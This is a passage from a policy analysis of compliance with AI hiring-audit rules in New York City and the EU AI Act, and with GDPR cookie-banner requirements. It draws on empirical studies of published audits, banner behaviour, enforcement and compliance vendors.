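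One employer published a bias audit with a long preface saying that its tool was not covered. A few others posted statements that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the definition also covers a tool that outweighs every other factor.

A longer search had a similar result. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten firms, had one. An industry report they cite found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software. Much of that software may only store and sort applications, so we can't assume that every company using it has a covered tool. Still, it is hard to believe that only about ten do.

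Gerchick and colleagues also found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a 2024 report, although the law requires a new audit every year while a tool is in use. The other employers may have dropped their tools, changed their minds about whether the law applied to them, or stopped complying.

### What the published audits show

The audits centre on a number called the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, this is the share of a group that advances, divided by the share of the most successful group that advances. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the calculation is:

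men: 50 / 100 = 0.50  
women: 40 / 100 = 0.40  
impact ratio for women: 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

That result is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a long-standing American rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is generally treated as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. Such a ratio is only a reason to look further. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of ten or more about one time in six.

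If another 25 applicants were rejected and nobody had recorded their sex, the audit would have to state how many there were, but it would leave them out of the calculation and still report an impact ratio of 0.80. If all 25 were women, the women's selection rate would really be 40 / 125 = 0.32, and the impact ratio would be 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64. If all 25 were men, both groups would have a selection rate of 0.40, and the ratio would be 1.00.

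In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several these people far outnumbered the rest. The researchers calculated how much this could affect the results. If a group has *n* known members, *s* of whom advanced, and *x* applicants are unrecorded, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). At the lower rate, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8.

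That is a worst case, since it assigns every applicant whose race or sex was not recorded to the group being examined. When the researchers instead assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share that could fall below 0.8 dropped to 28%. The lower figure is more believable, but it is still large for a document whose only purpose is to report this ratio.

Even taken at face value, 53% of the audits contain a warning sign: at least one impact ratio below 0.8. These low ratios all appeared when the auditors broke the results down by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. The 53% is not directly comparable with Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, because it counts audits rather than ratios. An audit can contain twenty or more ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the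 53%.

A tool can also easily achieve a good ratio without being fair. For tools that give scores, the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women advance at a third of the men's rate. Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits, warned the city in January 2023 that the measure could be misleading for some distributions of scores.

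Some audits had hardly any connection with real hiring. The rule allows made-up test data when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. This is means-ends decoupling in which even the means take very little effort. Such an audit can be complete, on time and properly published, but a job seeker can learn nothing about the tool from it.

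The worst audit results may never have appeared online. Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. The auditors also said some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

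An employer with a bad audit has a reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues calculate that ignoring the law costs at most $547,500 a year, and only if the city notices. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit that could cost the employer far more, and the law offers no protection in return for disclosure.

### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Comptroller judged the system "ineffective". DCWP had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

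Those 32 were the wrong companies to choose because all of them came from lists of employers that had already published audits. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that DCWP used lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Employers that had posted an imperfect audit therefore ran some risk of criticism, while those that had posted nothing were left out.

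For everyone else, the city relied on complaints, few of which reached it. The state's auditors called the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to take the matter up with the employer. To complain, a rejected applicant would also have to know that software had ranked them, which they were supposed to learn from the missing notice.

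DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Under null compliance, that is true but means very little, because an agency that waits for complaints would see no such evidence whether or not employers complied. DCWP accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to look fully into the potential violations that the auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt, who report these refusals, work for DCI Consulting, which sells Local Law 144 audits and benefits when employers expect a crackdown. The refusals, however, make a crackdown less likely.

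The city may be taking a stricter approach. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), warns of more aggressive enforcement across DCWP's work, now that the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. Neither the added enforcement nor the study helps an inspector tell whether a firm has no tool or is hiding one.

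Other lawmakers have adopted the definition without the audit requirement. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law, in force from October 2027, that requires employers to disclose a tool when its output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. Employers will have to decide for themselves what is substantial. The law improves on New York's approach in one way, because it allows courts and the state's human rights commission to consider an employer's bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. That gives a firm some reason to test its tool and even to show the results.

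### Avoision under the AI Act

The employer that cut its software's weight from 40 points to 35 may have wanted recruiters to exercise more judgement. If it only wanted to escape the audit, its conduct fits what legal scholars call avoision, which falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) apply three tests for avoision in *Red Teaming AI Policy*: the conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against the law's purpose, and make economic sense for the firm.

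Null compliance, which concerns what outsiders know, often occurs alongside avoision, which concerns what the firm does. But a firm can practise avoision openly, by announcing that it has redesigned a product to fall outside a rule.

Yew and colleagues identify three kinds of move a firm can try under the AI Act: staying outside its scope, fitting into an exemption, or landing in a category with lighter duties. These are mostly predictions, drawn from the Act's text and from how companies have avoided other rules. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers switched to radiation and chemicals, which altered the plants without making them "genetically modified" in law. The Act's high-risk rules for hiring tools will not apply until December 2027, so firms have had little occasion to try these moves on them. But firms have a motive, since one estimate that Yew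 and colleagues cite puts the cost of bringing some systems into compliance at up to €400,000.

The Act excludes software that follows rules written solely by people. To try to qualify, a company that screens job applicants could have a language model produce a long table of keywords and points, then sell a simple program that adds up each applicant's total. Yew and colleagues call this kind of disguise "reverse AI washing". The table would still penalise career gaps if the model did. However, the company's lawyers would struggle to argue that people alone had written the rules.

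A firm might also present the ranking as advice that a recruiter may ignore, and argue that a system which only advises has no real autonomy. This argument looks weak too, because the Act's definition of an AI system expressly mentions recommendations. A third option is to run the software outside the EU, have someone there read the ranking, and send only that person's decision to the European employer. The Act's drafters foresaw something like this and wrote in a recital (part of the explanatory preamble) that the Act covers output intended for use in the EU. A court would have to decide whether a decision based on a ranking is still the system's output.

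**Exemptions.** The Act does not apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A screening company might describe a year-long trial with three employers as a research project. But the trial would reject real applicants, which makes "solely" hard to defend and brings the conduct closer to plain evasion. Yew and colleagues worry more about less clear-cut cases, in which data or models from exempt research later end up in a commercial product. The exemption for open-source systems would help this company less, because it does not cover high-risk systems.

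Providers have the heaviest duties, and they can avoid some of them by changing how they or their products are categorized, which can take as little as a sentence. Yew and colleagues describe providers "narrowing intended uses", so that a customer who goes beyond those uses takes on the provider's duties. They also expect some firms to market a product made for a sensitive field, such as education, as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

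The seller of a general office assistant can prohibit customers from using it for recruitment in its terms of use, and then say that it never offered a high-risk system. If an HR department uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the department may become the provider under Article 25 of the EU AI Act.

A clause that rules out use in recruitment may be sincere. A firm that has never tested its assistant on CVs is right to tell customers not to use it on them, and some will comply. But the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's sales material and technical documentation as well as by its instructions, so the clause shouldn't protect a company whose website offers a CV-ranking template. An authority could also ask how many accounts the company has closed for breaching the clause. If the company has closed none and earns a good part of its revenue from HR departments,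 it is probably making little effort to enforce the clause.

Of these moves, disclaimers deserve the most attention from regulators because they cost almost nothing, leave the product unchanged, and shift the burden to customers who are less able to handle it. Rebuilding a product around a keyword table or moving recruiters abroad, by contrast, costs money and makes the product worse.

### Giving up the tool

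A firm can also put itself outside a rule's scope by stopping the activity the rule covers. One employer told Consumer Reports that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. Wright and colleagues treat this as a sign that the law may be working, because it makes employers consider whether they need the software.

Applicants to that company's New York jobs no longer risk rejection by a biased algorithm, but their overall risk of unfair rejection may have risen or fallen, depending on what replaced the tool. Suppose women advanced at 0.8 times the men's rate under the software. If recruiters working alone advance women at 0.9 times the men's rate, withdrawing the tool has helped women, and if the ratio is 0.7, it has harmed them. The law doesn't require an audit of recruiters' decisions, so the effect will probably go unmeasured.

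The volume of applications makes careful human review an expensive alternative to software. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, told the city in January 2023 that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one fiscal year. Reading them at 36 seconds each would take about 3,700 hours, or roughly two full-time recruiters. At five minutes each, it would take about 30,700 hours, or around 17 recruiters. An employer that gives up its software without hiring anyone will end up reading each application in about 36 seconds or using a cruder filter, such as which university the applicant attended.

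An employer can also withdraw in name only, by moving the software from 40 points to 35 and otherwise carrying on as before. The employer that wrote to Consumer Reports still used its tools outside New York, so any bias in them continued to affect applicants in other cities.

Withdrawing a tool should count as risk reduction when the tool was bad and the firm can say what replaced it. A system that guesses at personality from facial expressions is a clear case, since almost any structured interview would be better. Whether withdrawing an ordinary CV ranker reduces risk is uncertain without figures for the human process, and Wright and colleagues recommend that laws of this kind require employers to publish those figures too. So far, the published evidence of withdrawal in New York is little more than one company's email.

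### Registers

Both research teams recommend a central public collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers submit each audit to the enforcing agency, which would post it in a standard format and keep the old versions. During their search, the researchers found that some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before they had saved a proper copy.

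A register of this kind would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours, and employers could not quietly delete bad results after filing them. But it would do little about null compliance, because an employer that thinks the law does not cover it would file nothing. A missing filing would be as hard to interpret as a missing web posting is now.

To fix that, the law would have to require silent firms to report. Every employer above a certain size could file a short yearly declaration stating whether any software scores, ranks or filters its applicants, which product it uses, and, if it claims to be outside the audit rule, why. Most could complete it in ten minutes. An inspector could then compare two customers of the same vendor and ask why only one of them thinks it needs an audit. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or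 ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would make the form even shorter and end the argument about 40 points and 35.

A declaration is still self-reporting. New York City keeps a public list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, and Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes how the city relies on those agencies to report them. A private employer facing a lawsuit has far more to lose from reporting honestly than a city agency does, so a register of employers would need spot checks. Inspectors would ask a random sample of the firms that declared "no tool" to open their recruitment software and show what a recruiter sees.

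## Obeying the wording of a rule and defeating its purpose: cookie banners

Researchers who searched for New York's hiring audits mostly found none and could not tell what their absence meant. Cookie banners are much easier to study because anyone can open a website, see whether it asks permission to track them, press "reject" and check what the site does next. Researchers have done this on tens of thousands of sites, so there is good evidence of what firms do when a rule requires a notice that costs them money.

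### Consent, and why websites prefer a yes

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a visitor logged in or store the contents of a shopping basket. Others let advertising companies recognise the same person on many sites and build a profile of them. Under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, a site needs consent before it stores or reads anything on a visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has asked for. The exception covers cookies for logins and baskets but not those for advertising.

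The GDPR defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and people must give it by a clear affirmative act. According to Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, this means a site has to wait for an answer to its banner before it sets tracking cookies, and it can't treat scrolling as a yes. It also can't tick the boxes in advance, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in the 2019 Planet49 case. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and regulators have mostly concluded that refusing must be as easy as accepting.

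Websites have a good reason to dislike these rules, because they tend to earn less when a visitor refuses cookies. Advertisers pay more to reach people whose interests they know, as Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*. Websites also control the design of their banners, and many therefore use dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. A site might put "accept" on a bright button and "reject" in small grey text, or leave "reject" off the first screen and put it under "settings", where visitors have to hunt for it.

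Nouwens and colleagues found that removing "reject all" from the first page of a consent pop-up raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. They gave 40 volunteers a browser extension that inserted eight different pop-ups into the pages they visited during ordinary browsing. Few volunteers looked for the missing option, and 93% of interactions ended on the first page. Volunteers chose particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers, although consent is legally supposed to be specific.

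The volunteers lived in the United States and were mostly young and university-educated, so the exact figures may not hold for Europeans who have clicked through thousands of real banners. But many came from a computer science department's mailing list and should have been harder to fool than most people.

Suppose a news site shows ten million advertisements a month, and each thousand targeted ones earn €2 more than untargeted ones. An extra 22 points of consent is then worth:

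10,000,000 × 0.22 × €2 / 1,000 = €4,400 a month

The site earns that by moving one button.

A site can comply at three levels. It can show a banner, make refusing as easy as accepting, and stop tracking people who refuse. Refusing gives a visitor more privacy only if the site reaches the last level, which is also the hardest to see from outside.

### Showing a banner

*Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these studies, covering about 97,000 sites popular in 15 countries. The researchers wrote a program that visits each site from a German internet address, finds the banner, reads it and presses its buttons. The program found tracking cookies on 64,828 sites and no banner on 32% of those. It sometimes misses a banner, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 25%.

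Clarke and Mehrnezhad (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility*, found a banner on 51% of the 2,061 sites their program reached in May 2026. They call every missing banner a violation, which probably overstates the problem, because a site that uses only essential cookies doesn't need a banner.

Some sites show a banner only to visitors from certain places. In December 2024, Grossman and colleagues visited 1,003 EU sites from Paris and again from New York. Of these, 115 showed a banner in Paris but not in New York, and 64 of those banners were fully compliant. The GDPR covers EU websites wherever their visitors are, so the firms behind those 64 sites had built a lawful banner and then switched it off for people they thought unlikely to complain.

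### Making refusal as easy as acceptance

In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues checked the 10,000 most visited websites in the United Kingdom and collected 680 consent pop-ups made by five software vendors. They set three minimum conditions: the visitor must actively consent, refusing everything must take no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box may start out ticked. Only 11.8% of the pop-ups met all three.

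Half of the banners studied had no "reject all" button, and 56% had pre-ticked boxes. About a third treated actions such as scrolling or merely visiting the site as consent. Among banners that listed the companies receiving data, the median number of companies was 315, and reading their descriptions would have taken about 32 minutes on average. With that much to read, even perfect buttons would probably not have produced informed consent.

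Banners have improved since then. Bouhoula and colleagues, working from a 2023 list of sites, found that 56.7% of banners with an accept button had no reject button. When Grossman and colleagues labelled banners by hand in December 2024, 60.6% of those on EU sites offered "accept" and "reject" together on the first screen. Because the studies sampled different sites, the figures clearly show the direction of change but not its size.

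As the buttons improved, firms steered users toward "accept" more subtly. Grossman and colleagues ran 894 compliant banners through a computer vision model that estimates which parts of an image draw the eye. On 38% of them, "accept" stood out from the other buttons by at least 7%, while "reject" was the most prominent button on fewer than 8%. Prominent "accept" buttons were more common on EU sites (42%) than elsewhere (29%), as would be expected if firms that can no longer hide the "reject" button make it dull instead. These figures are based on estimated attention and don't measure how many people changed their answer.

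Other sites respond by charging visitors who refuse tracking. Grossman and colleagues found that 6.3% of EU sites made visitors either accept tracking or pay for a subscription. Most national regulators tolerate this if the price is fair, but nobody has settled what a fair price is.

Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, looked for newer tricks like these. They started with 14,000 sites, but their program extracted banners from only about 1,960, including 838 on EU sites. Among the EU banners, 8% charged for refusal, and the program found no way to withdraw consent on 42%. They also report that refusing took more clicks than accepting on 61%.

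I̶t is hard to know what to make of that last number.

Refusing usually takes extra clicks because a banner offers only "accept" or makes visitors open a second screen to refuse, but the same study found no banners of either kind. It also found no highlighted "accept" buttons, which doesn't fit with what Grossman and colleagues saw. The findings on payment and withdrawal look more useful than the click count.

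In the newest figures, from Clarke and Mehrnezhad's crawl in May 2026, 33% of sites with a banner gave no direct way to refuse, and another 17% offered one but made it visually less prominent. They ran the crawl from the United Kingdom, where the law has started to diverge from the EU's. Since February 2026, British sites have been able to use some low-risk analytics cookies without consent if they explain them and let people opt out.

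### Tracking after a refusal

Bouhoula and colleagues tested whether refusal works by having their program press "reject", browse a few more pages and then examine the cookies. The program counted a site as tracking only if it found at least two cookies for advertising or analytics. Of the 16,231 sites with a reject button, 65.4% set tracking cookies after the program pressed it. Of all the sites with a banner, 73.4% set them before the visitor chose anything.

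The study found at least one potential violation of any kind on 72.2% of the 85,443 sites it crawled successfully. Clarke and Mehrnezhad quote this figure as 90.2%, but the original paper reports 72.2%.

In a hand-checked sample of 500 sites, the program flagged 54 for ignoring a refusal and was wrong about five. If the same share of all its flags were wrong, about 59% of sites with a reject button would still be ignoring refusals. But the program also missed 29 of the 78 sites in the sample that ignored refusals, so the true rate could well be higher than 65%.

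Singh and colleagues report that cookies persist after refusal on 23% of EU banners, a much lower figure, but they divide by all banners rather than only those with a reject button. Their figure for cookies set before any choice, 44%, is also lower than Bouhoula's. Some of that drop may be real improvement, but the two programs define tracking differently.

Estimates of non-compliance can depend heavily on what is measured. An earlier study by Célestin Matte and colleagues examined sites using an industry standard for recording consent and found that only 5% recorded a yes when the visitor had said no. Bouhoula and colleagues examined the cookies on sites using the same standard and found tracking after refusal on 82%. The samples are years apart, but a site can evidently record a refusal correctly and keep tracking. An auditor who checked only the consent records would have passed most of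 these sites.

Popular sites had better-looking banners and worse behaviour behind them:

| Popularity band | Tracks without a banner | Banner has no reject button | Tracks after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 24% | 55% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 34% | 58% | 64% |
| 100,000 | 49% | 64% | 56% |
| 500,000 | 56% | 64% | 57% |

Bouhoula and colleagues call this a "façade of compliance". The pattern may partly arise because large sites probably carry more cookies to begin with, so they are more likely to have two left after a refusal. A site owner may also embed a video player or a map without realising that it sets its own cookies. Bouhoula and colleagues blame a mixture of ignorance and malice, which a crawler can't tell apart, but a reject button that doesn't stop tracking is policy-practice decoupling whatever the cause.

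People who accept cookies and later change their minds fare little better. In *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024) studied the world's 200 most popular sites, accepting cookies and then trying to withdraw consent. On 69 of the 120 sites where they could check, the advertising and analytics cookies remained. A leftover cookie doesn't prove that anyone is still reading it, but it makes further tracking possible. In a larger group of 281 sites, they found 101 where outside companies learned that the visitor had accepted but not that the visitor had withdrawn.

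### Six years of archived banners

Most of these studies examined banners at a single point in time. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, reconstructed how banners changed between September 2018 and September 2024. They replayed copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries, combining two public web archives, and ran a version of Bouhoula and colleagues' program on copies from 25 dates in that period.

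To follow the same sites over time, they concentrated on 2,479 that had a banner throughout. In September 2018, 73 of these, or 2.94%, let visitors refuse. Six years later 760 did, or 30.66%. In the first six months, the number of banners offering only "accept" rose, as sites that had merely announced their cookies added an "accept" button. The number of sites that let visitors refuse grew most in 2022 and between December 2023 and September 2024.

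Dimova and colleagues' figures for reject options are probably too low. When they checked 500 sites by hand, their method had caught only 53% of the banners. The archive also captured its pages from the United States, and some EU sites hide their banners from American visitors. Three months after the archive series ends, Grossman and colleagues found "accept" and "reject" side by side on 60.6% of EU banners. Dimova and colleagues had found a lower share even though they counted a reject option on any screen. However, Grossman's sample leaned towards very popular sites, and banners that date from 2018 may have older designs. The upward trend is easier to believe than either percentage, because the archive had similar gaps in most years.

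The series covers only what the banner offers. Nobody has a comparable six-year record of whether refusal stops tracking. The closest evidence is a comparison by Bouhoula and colleagues of sites using one vendor's banner software. The share of those sites that ignored refusals fell from 66% to 55% in about two years, so most still ignored them.

### Fines, guidance and complaints

France is the best place to see what made sites change. Its data protection authority, the CNIL, published detailed recommendations on cookies in 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to comply. Dimova and colleagues found no jump in reject options after the recommendations or after the deadline. On 31 December 2021, the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. By March 2022, 16% more French sites had a reject option, and a further 22%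 had added one by September.

Some sites may have reacted to the fines and others to Google, which announced a new banner in April 2022. The French series covers only 81 sites, so a few dozen decisions account for the jump. Vincent Toubiana, who co-wrote the study, also works for the CNIL, as the study discloses. This doesn't make the finding wrong, but a researcher with no stake in the CNIL's reputation should repeat the study.

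Comparing countries gives a less tidy picture. Dimova and colleagues counted 287 cookie cases brought by national authorities and noted which authorities had published guidance. This is a selection from their results:

| Country | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 | Cookie cases | Total fines | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 61% | 15 | None recorded | Yes |
| Spain | 43% | 74 | €37 million | Yes |
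| Slovakia | 43% | None recorded | None recorded | No |
| France | 42% | 43 | €645 million | Yes |
| Belgium | 31% | 34 | €0.6 million | Yes |
| Greece | 21% | 4 | €0.4 million | Yes |
| Lithuania | 14% | None recorded | None recorded | No |

Across 23 countries, compliance had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of cases and 0.62 with published guidance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of banners with a reject option, averaged from the study's country figures, was about 38% in the 13 countries with guidance and 24% in the 10 without.

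This seems to conflict with the French case, in which guidance achieved nothing until the fines arrived. But countries with guidance may differ from the others in ways that also affect compliance. Eight of the ten countries without it are in central and eastern Europe, where regulators may have smaller budgets and websites may earn less from advertising. Guidance may also be what makes a later fine effective, because site owners who read about the fine can look up exactly what to change. The CNIL had published its recommendations before it punished anyone. A correlation across 23 countries can't show which explanation is right. Slovakia, with no recorded cases or guidance, did as well as Spain, perhaps because its sites copied changes that began elsewhere.

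Regulators also give different advice. The Italian authority's guidelines say a visitor's first action on a banner should be to consent, never to refuse, which is nearly the opposite of the French position.

Court rulings that set one simple test have worked especially well. Around half of banners had pre-selected options in 2019, the year of the Planet49 judgment. By 2022 a study found them on 1.9%, and Grossman and colleagues found them on 1.3% of EU banners in 2024. Sites can easily untick a box, anyone can see whether they have, and after the judgment no lawyer could defend leaving it ticked.

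Complaints can work without any fine. In May 2021, noyb, a privacy campaign group based in Vienna, sent draft complaints to more than 500 sites that used OneTrust's consent management platform (software for cookie banners). By August, 42% had fixed problems. Many of those fixes must have been partial, because noyb still filed 422 formal complaints that month, and only about 300 sites would have been left if 42% had fixed everything. Dimova and colleagues still see the effect in their data, where the share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. Site owners seem to have made most of these changes themselves, with little push from the platform vendors.

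That is a remarkable result for a campaign group with a crawler and a template letter. It probably worked because each site received a complaint that listed the faults in its own banner and set a deadline, whereas site owners can assume that a regulator's general guidance is meant for someone else.

### From cookie banners to AI notices

A chatbot notice under the AI Act resembles the part of a cookie banner that is easy to check, because it is on the screen. A researcher could open a thousand chatbots and record which ones tell users they are talking to a machine. If an authority clearly specifies how the notice must look and then acts against a few well-known firms, most others will probably add one. Some will choose the faintest wording and the least visible position the rule allows. A campaign group could send draft complaints about those too.

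A website loses income when visitors refuse cookies, which gives it a reason to undermine the banner. Few providers have much reason to undermine a chatbot notice, because it doesn't ask users to make a choice, and most customers who want to change a delivery date will carry on typing. The exceptions are products that earn more when people forget they are talking to software, such as companion apps and some sales agents. An authority with limited staff should look at these first.

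Unlike a refusal on a cookie banner, a chatbot notice also doesn't require the firm to stop tracking anyone. The provider has met its duty once users know they are talking to a chatbot, so a firm has less room to display one thing and do another. The weakness is that users may not notice the text. In the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, volunteers ignored 106 pop-ups that left the page usable and only 28 that blocked it. A small line of text above a chat window will probably get less attention than either kind of pop-up.

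Machine-readable marks on synthetic images and audio are more like a cookie banner's reject button, because a firm can say it marks its output even if the marks are missing or disappear when someone crops the file. To check, someone has to generate some output and test it, just as Bouhoula and colleagues checked cookies after pressing "reject".

Notices to job applicants are the hardest to check with a crawler, because a crawler can't apply for a job. As in New York, authorities also can't rely on applicants to complain. To enforce the duty to notify applicants, they will need inspectors who can ask an employer which software it uses and what it sent to the last hundred people it rejected.

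## Buying compliance from specialists

Alder and Birch, the two screening companies, wrote their compliance files from the same template. Many firms buy such a template because few employ anyone who can turn a regulation into a risk file, a bias test and a staff manual. The compliance industry consists of the vendors, auditors, certifiers and advisers who sell this help.

Birch might start by buying software that stores its policies, gathers evidence such as training records and access logs, and sends reminders to staff who miss a deadline. An auditor would then examine the company and write a report. A certification body would issue a certificate, which Birch's customers could accept instead of doing their own checks. Lawyers and consultants would tell Birch which rules apply and what its competitors do about them.

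Clear rules create little work for compliance specialists. Once the EU's Court of Justice had ruled against pre-ticked cookie boxes, a site owner only had to untick them. But the AI Act requires an employer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, without defining how much competence that is. So the employer buys what other employers have bought, and if an authority objects, it can at least say that it followed common practice. Edelman described similar copying among American employers, but here the employer pays a vendor for it. The vendor earns more while the law stays vague, and if it sells one template to a thousand customers, it also helps decide what the law means in practice.

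There is still a good case for buying help. A vendor can read the Act once for all its customers, and a firm of twenty people with no lawyer will probably do better with a decent checklist than with nothing.

Investors like the compliance business. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) quotes the founder of a compliance software startup, who argues that software companies now need to work in heavily regulated fields and make products that customers seldom leave. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* estimates that Vanta, a leading vendor, had yearly revenue of about $220 million when it raised money in 2025, and that its rival Drata had $98 million that January. These are outside estimates, and both companies built their businesses on security compliance rather than AI rules. Reliable counts of AI governance jobs or AI management certificates are hard to find, and the best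 growth figures for any part of the industry are for cookie banners.

### The companies behind the banners

A consent management platform supplies a website with its banner and records visitors' choices. Dimova and colleagues found these platforms on 11.6% of the archived sites they studied in 2018 and 40.29% in 2024. Customers also moved from free tools to paid ones. Cookies Consent, a free open-source program, ran on 53% of the sites that had a platform in 2018 and on 6% in 2024, while Cookiebot's share rose from 10% to 24% and OneTrust's from under 1% to 20%.

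Their banners differed a great deal:

| Who supplied the banner | Banners with a reject option, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cookiebot | 55.16% |
| OneTrust | 49.19% |
| No platform | 26.69% |
| Cookies Consent | 13.39% |

Dimova and colleagues nevertheless conclude that site owners drove the improvement in banners and that the platforms had little influence. They note that sites without a platform improved at about the same time as sites with one. Regulators and campaigners had mostly put pressure on site owners rather than vendors. No large platform ever moved all its customers to a banner with a reject option, whereas one that pushed hard for compliance might have moved 90% of them.

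The large gaps in the table are difficult to reconcile with the conclusion that platforms matter little. A Cookiebot banner was four times as likely to let visitors refuse as a Cookies Consent banner, and twice as likely as one a site had built itself.

This may be partly because careful owners choose careful vendors. An owner who pays for Cookiebot probably worries more about the law than one who installed a free program in 2018 and forgot about it. Geography may also matter, since Cookiebot comes from Denmark, which has the highest share of reject options. But the vendor's default settings could matter too, because many owners never change them.

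A rough calculation shows how much could be at stake. Take the three named platforms, keep each one's reject rate fixed at its 2024 level, and change only their shares of the market:

2018 shares: (53.19 × 13.39 + 10.32 × 55.16 + 0.83 × 49.19) / 64.34 = 21%  
2024 shares: (5.94 × 13.39 + 23.81 × 55.16 + 20.03 × 49.19) / 49.78 = 48%

Some of the difference must come from the kind of owner each vendor attracts. If the platform had caused all of it, the move from one free tool to two paid ones would have more than doubled the share of banners with a reject option among these customers, even if nobody had edited an existing banner. The move also can't explain why sites with no platform improved.

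The 90% test also seems too strict. Site owners can edit their banners, so a better default could add a reject button to thousands of sites and still leave a large minority without one. Cookiebot's biggest improvement came between June 2020 and December 2021, before the general rise of 2022. The vendor may have caused this improvement, although the guidance the Danish authority published in 2020 could also explain it.

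So the data support the claim that owners made many of the changes, but not that vendors matter little. It seems more likely that vendors could have done a lot and mostly didn't try. Their customers earn more when visitors accept tracking. Dimova and colleagues describe vendors that sell "consent optimization" and let customers test which layout wins the most acceptances, and cite research showing that some platforms steer new customers towards less private settings during installation. Following sites that switch vendors would help settle how much vendors matter. If a reject button appeared on the day of the switch, and the owner had never edited the old banner, the new vendor's default would be the obvious explanation.

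Cookiebot, OneTrust and Google's platform together served about 60% of the sites that used a consent platform, though the figure for Google may be too high because it includes sites that used only its tool for dealing with ad blockers. Because the market is concentrated, a regulator that persuaded these three companies to change their defaults could reach more sites than it could by writing to each site. The same would apply to AI compliance software if a few vendors came to dominate it. If a vendor changed its template so that Birch couldn't close its risk file until someone entered a failed test or explained why there wasn't one, the change would reach all the vendor's customers at once.

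### Free checkers for the AI Act

A small firm's first contact with the compliance industry may be a free online questionnaire for working out which parts of the AI Act apply to its product. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined twelve of these tools in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. Six came from companies, and some providers also advertise paid advice or governance software. The most popular checker, run by a non-profit, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

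The researchers recorded which articles of the Act each tool dealt with in its questions or results. This is a selection:

| Subject | Tools that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | 10 |
| Whether a system is high-risk (Article 6) | 10 |
| Notices and labels (Article 50) | 9 |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | 6 |
| Data governance (Article 10) | 5 |
| Designing for human oversight (Article 14) | 5 |
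| Deployers' duties (Article 26) | 5 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | 3 |

The tools are good at sorting products into categories, which takes a few multiple-choice questions, but much weaker on the work that follows. Article 26 is the most important article for an employer that uses a CV screener, yet seven of the twelve tools, including the European Commission's own checker, would not have shown it to that employer.

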